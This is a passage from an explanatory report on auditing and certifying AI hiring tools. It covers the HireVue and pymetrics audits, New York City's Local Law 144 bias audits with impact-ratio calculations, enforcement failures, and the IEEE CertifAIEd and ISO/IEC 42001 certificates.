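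Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Suppose the CV-scoring tool screens applicants for two jobs, each with 100 men and 100 women. It invites 60 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 1.0 because the tool has invited 90 men and 90 women in total.

These results do not contradict the 2020 audit. The auditors confirmed that pymetrics tested its models on the bias group before releasing them, while the later study measured outcomes for actual applicants. The company said it also checked models in use and replaced any that failed. The auditors mentioned these checks as a safeguard in case the bias group was unrepresentative, but did not audit them. The checks may have missed some of the positions in the later study, or pymetrics may have acted only after many people had applied.

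The later study has limits too. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how well the games predicted job performance, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, and the researchers expect this led them to underestimate the problem.

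### Audit theatre

Audit theatre is also called audit washing. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu compared it with greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate what they do for the environment. They warned that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives false assurance that a company follows laws and norms, and can even excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. They wanted it to be clear who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is done, and what standards it uses.

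An audit can mislead even if everyone involved is honest. The scope may be too narrow, the company may choose the criteria, or the auditor may see too little evidence. The company may then publish only the flattering parts, and there may be no consequences if the product fails. The HireVue and pymetrics audits had different weaknesses.

Every audit has limits, which matter most when they exclude a likely harm or when readers assume the audit covered more. Brookings argues that ORCAA did not examine the types of model most likely to be biased. ORCAA checked whether HireVue's scores matched those trained human reviewers would have given, but this would not reveal a bias the reviewers shared. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes that audits of hiring software should bring out the assumptions that justify using it. The pymetrics auditors did not test one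 such assumption, that games can show who will do a job well. HireVue did commission a second audit, of its psychological methods, and published it separately (HireVue, 2021). The most serious omission from the pymetrics audit turned out to be the checks on models in use.

The company also helped choose the criteria. The auditors agreed to use pymetrics' fairness standard, the four-fifths rule, which came from American regulators. This ruled out some findings in advance. A model can select women as often as men, and Black applicants as often as white ones, but still select very few Black women. Wilson and colleagues report that pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations, but that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could have led to legal disputes. The rule also cannot detect harm that builds up across employers. Bommasani and colleagues found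 that 4% of people who applied for ten positions received no recommendation for any of them, more than chance would predict.

ORCAA's criteria were more open, since people outside HireVue helped decide what mattered. But most of their concerns had no threshold, and ORCAA wrote that "areas of concern" did not mean failure to meet an agreed standard. It is hard to see how HireVue could have failed that part of the audit.

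The evidence was much stronger at pymetrics. ORCAA relied mainly on HireVue's accounts of its own tests, while the Northeastern team ran code and tried to produce a biased model. But the team assumed that pymetrics had supplied genuine code and data, and worked on a virtual computer that the company provided. They watched an employee train and release a model to confirm that the code matched what the company used. Brookings recommends that auditors look for signs that a company has manipulated the material, and generally not assume good faith.

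HireVue did worst on publication. Its publicity is the clearest example of audit theatre in either case, and it came after ORCAA had finished its report and been candid about the report's limits. The pymetrics auditors put their contract online and kept the right to publish bad results, although Brookings points out that they did not disclose specific bias figures for finished models.

Neither company faced a penalty for failing its audit. No law required these audits, and The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported that no industry standards or regulations held auditors or their clients to account. Pymetrics risked at most an unfavourable paper, and would have had 30 days to fix the problem before publication. HireVue could have left every item on ORCAA's list unfinished, since nobody was due to return and check.

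### The case for limited audits

An outsider could not have read pymetrics's code or attacked its bias tests without the company's consent, and Wilson and colleagues hoped that reasonable terms would persuade other companies to give similar access. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountable AI done well. That fairly describes how the audit was run, but the 2026 results make it less convincing as a description of the product.

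HireVue's audit produced weaker evidence but led to more documented fixes. Outsiders would have struggled to find the problem with short answers, because only the company could see which videos its software had set aside. According to Fortune, HireVue also learned that some groups might be less comfortable than others with a machine judging their interviews. Brookings, though critical, accepts that the audit was slightly more transparent than a purely private review and may have led to improvements.

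Others think weak audits do damage. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. The HireVue case partly supports both views. The repairs justified carrying out a limited audit, but not the company's claim that the audited case was representative.

### The companies since then

HireVue still sells assessments and now markets an "AI Interviewer", which it promotes in *Speed without science is a liability*. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) states that its platform does not make recruitment decisions and that candidates who want to challenge one must go to the employer. Yet in the case that ORCAA audited, employers rejected the lowest-ranked candidates without human review. The employers chose that arrangement, but HireVue's scores determined which candidates ranked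 lowest.

Harver, another hiring-software company, has owned pymetrics since August 2022. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 study, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported in *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* that both Harver and HireVue arranged audits of their products for New York City's law on hiring software.

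Harver has since overstated what one of these audits means. The auditing firm BABL AI examined Harver's Soft Skills Platform in July 2025. A public summary accompanying BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) says the findings show compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". The New York law requires a bias audit but sets no minimum impact ratio, so a tool can comply and still favour one group over another.

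## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

HireVue and pymetrics commissioned their audits voluntarily. Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to get an independent audit of certain hiring software every year and publish a summary of the results. This is the first legal requirement for audits of algorithmic bias, according to *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

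The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* that November. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then wrote two drafts of the detailed rules and held two public hearings. It adopted the final rules on 6 April 2023, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *New York City Adopts Final Rules* (2023), and began enforcing the law on 5 July.

### Which tools and employers the law covers

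The law applies to any "automated employment decision tool". This is software based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgement. The law exempts spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters. It covers tools that screen candidates as well as those that make the final choice, but only when the candidates have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion, so an employer does not need an audit to search a bank of CVs for people to approach.

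Whether the law covers a tool depends largely on the meaning of "substantially assist". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count under the city's rules: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. The CV-scoring tool from the earlier example is covered if everyone who scores 70 gets an interview and nobody reads the other CVs, but not if a recruiter gives equal weight to the score, work experience and a writing test. The employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool is covered and does not have to tell anyone the result.

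One of Groves's interviewees called this a huge loophole, because an employer can say that "there's always a human that ultimately clicks something". Another blamed heavy lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law. Lobbying also helped move the duty to get an audit from the companies that develop the tools to the employers that use them.

The job must also have a connection with the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies if the job is at least partly based in a New York City office, or is fully remote but attached to one. It also applies to employment agencies located in the city.

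### The audit, the published summary and the notices

The employer must make sure that the tool was audited within the year before it is used. The vendor does not have to arrange an audit, but it may commission one and offer the results to its customers. An auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either, and cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. State lawmakers have since begun to write rules for auditors.

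Before using the tool, the employer must put a summary of the latest audit on its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the resulting impact ratios. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer does not have to publish the full audit report.

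Employers must notify applicants and employees who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess and explain how to request an accommodation, for example for a disability. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough for job applicants. Anyone who asks in writing can also find out what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

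The law lets a candidate request another selection process but does not require the employer to agree. DLA Piper describes this as a right to "opt out" of the tool, which is a stronger right than the text gives.

### Penalties without a pass mark

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year of daily use could cost up to $546,500. Failing to notify a candidate is a further violation.

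A bad audit result does not violate Local Law 144, and the department confirms that the law requires no specific action after an audit. In the first worked example, the CV-scoring tool had an impact ratio of 0.69 for women. The employer could publish that number, notify its applicants and keep using the tool.

Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and a published ratio could become evidence in a lawsuit. But a rejected applicant would have to bring the case, or complain to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which handles discrimination claims separately. Groves considers it a serious flaw that the law relies on applicants to read a table of statistics and decide whether to object to the software, when they may fear that objecting will hurt their chances of getting the job.

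### How to calculate the impact ratio

The city's rules give two formulas. When a tool selects people to go forward, the auditor starts with each group's selection rate:

selection rate = people selected from the group ÷ all applicants from the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

When a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

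scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all people in the group who received a score

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The median is the score that half the sample falls above and half below, and it may be far from the score needed for an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the employer with a cut-off of 70, and the median score is 55. Fifty men and 50 women score above 55, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if only 15 women reach 70, compared with 30 men, women get interviews at half the rate of men. An auditor who uses only the scoring formula will miss this difference.

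Auditors must make the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations include groups such as Black women, which the contract for the pymetrics audit excluded from testing. The auditor may leave a category out of the calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, since a few people can greatly change a small group's ratio.

Groves reproduces a report that the auditor ConductorAI prepared for the broadcaster NBC. These are some of its results:

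| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2,007,072 | 47% | 1.00 |
| Men | 2,063,618 | 47% | 0.99 |
| Asian | 941,554 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black or African American | 796,447 | 48% | 0.96 |
| White | 1,457,444 | 46% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 470,904 | 45% | 0.89 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 29,612 | 43% | 0.85 |
| Asian men, not Hispanic | 547,776 | 51% | 1.00 |
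| Native American or Alaska Native men, not Hispanic | 17,000 | 41% | 0.82 |

The lowest ratio in the report, 0.82, is for a group that makes up about 0.4% of the applicants. ConductorAI could have left this group out but chose to include it. The group has 17,000 people, too many for the result to be due to chance in a small sample, so a fixed percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure.

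### The four-fifths rule

Many readers of these tables look for ratios below 0.80. That threshold comes from guidelines on employee selection that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a procedure disadvantages a group, intentionally or not.

Local Law 144 uses the ratio from the four-fifths rule but not its threshold of 0.8. Groves found that many auditors applied the threshold anyway, and an interviewee who had worked for a vendor said that everybody was scared to publish a number below it. Such a number is legal under the city's law but could help someone sue under another law. An employer with a poor result therefore has a reason to keep it private or to decide that Local Law 144 does not cover its tool.

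### How pooled data can hide a gap

Suppose employers A and B use the same tool, and each selects women at three quarters of the rate of men:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 100 of 400 (25%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 1.00 |

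At both employers, women's selection rate is less than four fifths of men's, but the gap disappears when the auditor pools the data. Two thirds of the women applied to employer A, which selects a larger share of its applicants than employer B, where three quarters of the men applied. This difference in where they applied offsets women's lower selection rate at each employer. In the pymetrics section's example, opposite gaps in two jobs cancelled out, whereas here the pooled ratio is 1 even though women do worse at both employers.

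The city allows an auditor to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and the department says they can be hiring for different types of jobs. An employer may rely on the result if it gave its own data to the auditor or is using the tool for the first time. Employers A and B could therefore both publish a ratio of 1.00, as could a third employer that had just bought the tool.

Pooling employers' records makes sense because an employer that fills a dozen jobs a year has too few applicants for a meaningful calculation, and a new customer has no records at all. If there are too few records available, the auditor may use test data, and the city requires only an explanation of where the data came from and why the auditor used them. The city could still require audits to report each large employer's own ratio next to the pooled one. Auditors are already free to add those figures,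 since the city's present requirements are a minimum.

The NBC report covers about four million applicants, almost as many as there are jobs in New York City. Such a large number suggests that the data came from many employers. If so, the table shows the tool's average effect across those employers, which may differ from its effect on NBC's own applicants.

### What the ratio leaves out

Neither formula accounts for validity, which is whether a score predicts how well someone will do the job. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would be useless, yet its impact ratio would be close to 1.00 for every large group. The ratio also does not show what causes a gap between groups.

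The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability either. Local Law 144 takes its categories from a form on which large American employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff to the federal government. An employer could publish excellent ratios for a CV-scoring tool that marks down anyone who graduated before 1990, or anyone with a two-year gap for medical treatment. Disability would be hard to add, because many applicants don't disclose it and a tool that disadvantages deaf people may work well for people who use wheelchairs. Age is easier to measure, and HireVue was comparing pass rates by age in 2020.

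Even for sex and race, the data may be poor. Many employers do not collect it. The rules prohibit auditors from inferring an applicant's group from other information, so applicants who have not stated theirs are counted as "unknown". Some auditors told Groves that they had nevertheless inferred sex and ethnicity from applicants' names. An employee of one audit company described a client that assumed half its applicants were women because about half the population is, so the resulting ratio would not be based on real data about the applicants' sex.

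The city also sets no standard for statistical significance, so a ratio of 0.79 based on 50 people can appear in the same table as one based on 50,000. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as a case study, notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reviewed published audits while building compliance software for the auditing firm Eticas. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), also lists the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered among the law's problems.

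### Searching employers' websites

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for audit summaries and notices. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices from 13.

The missing reports do not prove that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. An employer may not use hiring software, or may use it only for jobs outside the city. Its recruiters may give the software's score no more weight than anything else. It may have tried a tool and dropped it after seeing the audit. Or it may be using a covered tool illegally. A researcher cannot tell these cases apart without knowing what software each employer has and how its recruiters use it. Wright and colleagues named this situation "null compliance".

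The same problem affects the audits that employers did publish. Nearly all of them had impact ratios above 0.80. Most hiring tools may meet that threshold, or employers with worse results may have kept their audits private. In Groves, auditors described clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it, which gives some support to the second explanation. Nobody knows how many such clients there were, or whether they kept using the tools.

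### What the auditors experienced

Groves and colleagues at Data & Society, an American research institute, studied the law from the auditors' perspective between June 2023 and January 2024. They held 15 interviews with 17 practitioners and experts, most of whom sold audits or related services. (The report's methods section instead lists 17 interviews with 15 people.) The interviewees' firms prepared clients for audits, conducted audits, advised on how to improve the results, or certified that someone else had conducted an audit properly. Some did more than one of these. One interviewee who prepared clients refused to audit them as well, saying that auditors should do nothing that counts as advice.

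The auditors had little trouble with the calculations but struggled to get the data. Employers often had no demographic records, and vendors that did were sometimes reluctant to share them. One former employee of an audit company recalled having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". A hiring tool can disadvantage women even if nobody records applicants' sex, but some employers believed that they could not be biased because they did not collect data on sex or ethnicity.

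In the interviews, auditors also described some benefits of the law. They liked having one standard test and said the law had led some companies to manage their data and AI more carefully. One interviewee saw the law as an awful first attempt that had to come before better ones.

Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. The interviews are good evidence of how auditors worked and what hindered them, but weaker evidence about fairness, because the researchers did not measure who got jobs before and after the law. Most of the interviewees also stood to gain from a broader law with stricter enforcement.

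Groves counts about 20 published audits by March 2024 and compares them with the city's roughly 200,000 employers. The comparison implies more noncompliance than the evidence can establish, because many of those employers are small businesses that probably don't use this kind of software. The risk of getting caught seems to have mattered more than the size of the fines, which Groves also blames. Some auditors said clients were waiting to see whether the city would enforce the law at all, and half a million dollars in fines for a year of illegal use would worry most employers if they expected to pay it.

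### The state's audit of the city

Those clients faced little risk of enforcement in the law's first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller concluded that the enforcement system was "ineffective".

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes how the state auditors worked. The auditors interviewed staff at the department, the city's technology office and its human rights commission, and read the department's policies and complaint records. They called 311, the city's information line, as if they wanted to complain about a hiring tool. They also repeated the department's check of 32 companies that had published bias audits.

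The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in the whole period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). One reason may be that complaints were not getting through. DLA Piper reports that operators misdirected 75% of the test calls, so they never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

A better telephone line for complaints would solve only part of this problem. An applicant who receives no notice may never learn that software scored the CV, and so would not know to complain. A system based on complaints is therefore most likely to miss the employers that have ignored the law completely.

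The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office, but it used neither when it made its decisions about these companies.

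These 17 were potential violations, and nobody has established how many were real. The sample came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union and included only companies that had published something, so it can't be used to estimate how many employers used a covered tool and published nothing. It does show that a published audit was not necessarily a proper one, and that the city's own reviewers were unlikely to notice when one was not.

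### The city's reply and the changes in 2026

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence is true but not very reassuring, because the department had done little to look for violations. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, closer reviews of bias audits, and more use of the city's technical experts. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year.

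The department declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to investigating all of the possible violations that the state auditors had found. These refusals matter more than its promises, because better handling of complaints will achieve little if the department receives only one a year.

Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has given the department more money and staff, and that a new research and analytics division will help it with complex investigations. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised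 enforcing existing city laws.

This weakens the department's argument about resources, but there is little sign yet of a campaign against unaudited hiring tools. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but much of the new activity it describes concerns prices, subscriptions and customer service.

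The New York City Council has not fixed the weaknesses in Local Law 144 either. Its *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithms and automated hiring tools affect city employees, but does not change the audit requirements. Hoodline reported in May on a bill that would create an AI watchdog office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The office could make it easier to complain, but applicants would still need to know that a tool had assessed them.

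Connecticut's new law on hiring software, due to take effect in October 2027, draws on New York City's but requires detailed notices to applicants and employees instead of a bias audit. Employers there will still have some reason to test their tools, because courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases.

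## Two voluntary certificates: IEEE CertifAIEd and ISO/IEC 42001

New York City's bias audits produce impact ratios without passing or failing a tool, whereas a certifier either issues a certificate or refuses it. IEEE CertifAIEd and ISO/IEC 42001 are both voluntary certificates for AI. IEEE CertifAIEd covers the ethics of one AI product, service or system, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system for AI and does not certify any product.

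An IEEE certifier would review evidence about the CV-scoring tool, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would review how the vendor manages its AI work and might look at the tool only as one example, or not at all. An employer shopping for the tool could see either certificate on the vendor's website and conclude that an outsider had checked how the tool treats applicants.

### The four sets of IEEE criteria

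IEEE is a worldwide professional organisation for engineers that also publishes technical standards. It has been developing CertifAIEd since 2018, partly through groups of volunteers. In a press release about Vienna's certificate, IEEE (2021) described four sets of criteria:

| Criteria | What they cover | A question about the CV-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The values built into a system, and openness about choices in its development and operation | Can rejected applicants find out that software scored their CVs? |
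| Accountability | The responsibility of people and organisations for what the system does | Who can suspend the tool after a complaint? |
| Algorithmic bias | Systematic errors that lead to unfair outcomes | Do career breaks lower women's scores? |
| Privacy | Respect for people's private lives and public identities | Does the tool use personal details that have nothing to do with the job? |

Each set divides its subject into "drivers", which help it, and "inhibitors", which hinder it. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) has six drivers, including monitoring the system's behaviour and justifying any use of protected characteristics such as race or sex. Its one inhibitor is a lack of openness about how the organisation makes decisions. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022) has three inhibitors. One is "rubber stamping", or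 doing the minimum to achieve conformity or the appearance of it, so IEEE expects its assessors to look for audit theatre.

Some of the bias requirements are demanding. An organisation must not move a system to a new setting without adapting it and repeating the tests there. It also must not use intellectual property to block an investigation into bias. It must monitor outcomes and decide in advance how much bias would make it intervene. IEEE lets the organisation choose these thresholds but requires it to justify them, so a tool can pass without reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 or any other fixed figure.

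Assessors normally score the evidence from 1 to 5, and a 3 is usually enough to pass. They also record any critical problems. The overall score combines results on several smaller goals, so good paperwork could make up for weak test results unless the assessor treats those results as a critical problem.

The CertifAIEd criteria are not an IEEE standard, despite the name on the certificate, and a notice in capital letters at the front of the bias specification says so. Anyone can download the specifications for free, but they describe only the top level of the criteria, not the more detailed levels below it.

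### From risk profile to certificate

IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes four steps. First, an assessor authorised by IEEE meets the applicant to agree on which system to assess, the timetable and the budget. Second, they draw up an ethical profile of the system, listing the human values it could affect and how serious the effects could be.

This profile determines which of the four sets of criteria apply, and at which of three levels. A low-impact system has to meet the fewest requirements and a medium-impact system has to meet more. A high-impact system, one that is likely to harm people's health, safety or welfare, has to meet all of them.

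In the third step, the applicant collects evidence for each criterion. The assessor explains what the criteria mean and comments on the evidence. The applicant then submits a "Case for Ethics", a document arguing that the system meets the criteria. Finally, an IEEE Authorized Certifier independently reviews the document and related material, writes a report and decides whether to certify the system. A successful applicant receives a certificate, the right to display the CertifAIEd mark and an entry in IEEE's registry.

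The second step is the most vulnerable to pressure, because the assessor and the applicant must agree on the profile, and a lower risk level means less work for the applicant. The assessor's help with the evidence is also close to coaching, and one of the New York auditors refused to combine the two roles for this reason. The certifier's separate review is a safeguard, but it relies on what the applicant submits, and IEEE does not describe any tests the certifier runs on the system itself.

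It is also unclear how long the mark lasts. IEEE acknowledges that a certification is valid for a limited period and loses its value as technology, law and public expectations change, but the accountability specification does not specify the period. IEEE's published three-year period applies to its certificate for individual professionals, not to products. A buyer would need to ask which version of the system the certifier reviewed, and when.

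### Vienna's email classifier

The first real-world test of the scheme was a pilot with Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility and transport group owned by the City of Vienna. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, described the work on IEEE's website. The group's energy supplier, Wien Energie, received more than 1,000 customer emails a day. Someone had to skim each one and sort it into one of about 15 categories so that it reached the right team. Even at less than 30 seconds an email, this took one employee's entire working day.

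The company trained a model to do the sorting, using several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorised. A person still read every email afterwards and decided how to reply.

Five IEEE experts assessed the system. They considered 26 ethical values, such as dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, and rated how likely the classifier was to undermine each one. They judged the overall risk to be low and chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria. Because the risk was low, the company had to address only 43 of the criteria in that set. These included technical criteria, such as error analysis, and organisational ones, such as avoiding delay and indifference.

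As evidence, the company submitted software details, screenshots, meeting minutes, strategy papers and descriptions of people's roles. Its Case for Ethics was 150 pages long. *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022), a set of conference slides on AI in public administration, shows that IEEE led the risk rating and the choice of criteria. Under the procedure IEEE now describes, the applicant has a say in the risk profile.

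The experts commented on how far the system met each criterion and what the company could improve, then confirmed that the system deserved the certificate. Schabus does not report their scores, the share of emails that the model misfiled, or whether it misfiled emails in imperfect German more often. That last question falls under the bias criteria, which the experts did not select. Leaving them out was reasonable, because a misfiled email only delays a reply. But a customer who saw only the mark would not know that the certificate was based on just one of the four sets of criteria. Schabus, whose employer had just passed the assessment, praises the scheme as strict enough to protect the public.

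The publicity was much broader than the assessment. IEEE announced in a press release that Vienna was the first city to earn the mark and linked the award to the city's "digital humanism" strategy, without mentioning the email classifier. HireVue had exaggerated what its auditor examined, but in Vienna the exaggeration came from IEEE, which ran the certification scheme.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

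ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard has the same structure as their standards for managing quality and information security, and any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt it. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025) reproduces most of the clauses on policy and risk.

A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Its senior managers then adopt an AI policy. The policy must suit the company's purpose and commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the system. The managers also decide who is responsible for meeting the standard and who will report to them on how well the system works.

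Next, the company sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. For each risk it identifies, it estimates the likelihood and the possible consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the result with its criteria. The method must give consistent results when the company repeats it.

The company must also do an impact assessment covering each system's intended use and foreseeable misuse. For the CV-scoring tool, an obvious misuse would be screening applicants for a job it wasn't built to assess. The impact assessment is the part of ISO/IEC 42001 that most resembles an ethics audit, but the vendor does it rather than the outside auditor.

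To reduce its risks, the company chooses controls, which are any processes, policies, devices or practices that affect a risk. It must compare its choices with the list in Annex A of the standard to make sure it has not missed any necessary controls. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* lists 38 controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as data, responsible use and relationships with suppliers. Not all of them are compulsory, but the company must record the controls it needs in a statement of applicability and justify what it has included and left out. A designated manager then approves the plan and accepts any remaining risk.

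After that, the company monitors the results, audits itself and has senior managers review the system. If it finds it has broken a requirement, it must deal with both the immediate problem and its cause.

This process sets no maximum error rate or minimum impact ratio. The standard defines effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results, so a company with modest plans can count as effective. According to a note in iTeh Standards' text, controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

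### Initial audit, surveillance and recertification

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The first audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage two, they interview staff and examine records to check whether people do what the documents describe. Someone outside the audit team then decides whether to certify the company.

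A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier comes back at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system, and carries out a recertification audit before the certificate expires. The cloud-computing company AWS, for example, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later, with no findings.

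Contracts can give certifiers access to a client's suppliers as well. The *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) of UL, an American testing and certification company, require customers who outsource the development or operation of AI systems to direct their contractors to cooperate and share information with UL. A clause like this could have helped AstraZeneca's auditors get access to suppliers' training data, if the suppliers had agreed to it.

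### ISO/IEC 42006 and accreditation

A company that wants a certificate chooses and pays its certifier, so someone needs to check that the certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with rules for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). Its contents list includes conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, remote audits, surveillance, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates (ISO, 2025).

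The new standard has a compulsory annex on how long audits should take. Without it, certifiers could compete for clients by offering shorter and cheaper audits. The competence rules also matter, because an auditor with years of experience in information security may know little about how training data can bias a hiring model. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the market's newness as the reason for specific competence rules. BSI is Britain's national standards body and also sells certification.

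Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules. These bodies include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. Under UL's contract, accreditors may observe an assessment.

The accreditation body therefore checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the vendor's management system. Only the vendor has to check the CV-scoring tool. Better accreditation should make it harder to get a certificate without a working management system, but it does not add an independent test of the tool.

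AWS and the AI company Anthropic both announced their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. BSI received accreditation for this work from UKAS and RvA in November 2025 and, according to BSI, from ANAB in March 2026.

### What a real certificate covers

*Certificate No. 450027* (2026) is a one-page document that the certifier LL-C issued to Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen. LL-C last audited the company on site on 2 April 2026 and made its decision a week later. The certificate is valid until 8 April 2029, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

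Its scope covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and the continual improvement of products, and the use of AI in consulting services and internal processes. Both parts refer to version 02 of Auditdata's statement of applicability, which is dated three weeks before the on-site audit.

The certificate does not name any AI system or product. It is unclear whether it covers AI features in the products Auditdata sells, or only the AI tools its staff use to develop and run those products. The certificate also does not show which controls the company left out, what risks it accepted or whether the auditors found any problems. The statement of applicability would list the excluded controls, but the certificate gives only that document's version number and date.

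LL-C usefully states that the certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". If the CV-scoring vendor had a certificate with this wording, the vendor could not use it to label the tool as certified.

The scope of an AI laboratory's certificate can be harder to find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025 and directs readers to its Trust Center for a copy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date but no scope. An Anthropic help article about its commercial products lists the certificate and sends users of its consumer products to another page. This is a good reason to read the scope before assuming that the certificate covers every version of Claude, though it does not prove that the consumer products are excluded.

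AWS was more specific and named four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. The German software company SAP offers its statement of applicability to readers who want to know which controls it uses. Other companies claim too much. The software company Anaplan writes that an independently audited system "actually proves" a vendor's commitments to transparency and accountability. The audit is evidence only that the company has procedures for meeting those commitments and follows them.

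### The CV-scoring tool under each certificate

In the first worked example, the CV-scoring tool invited 80% of qualified applicants of either sex. Suppose the vendor releases a new version that treats men exactly as before but invites only 84 of the 120 qualified women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified and invited | 240 of 300 (80%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Not qualified but invited | 30 of 300 (10%) | 28 of 280 (10%) |
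| All invited | 270 (45%) | 112 (28%) |

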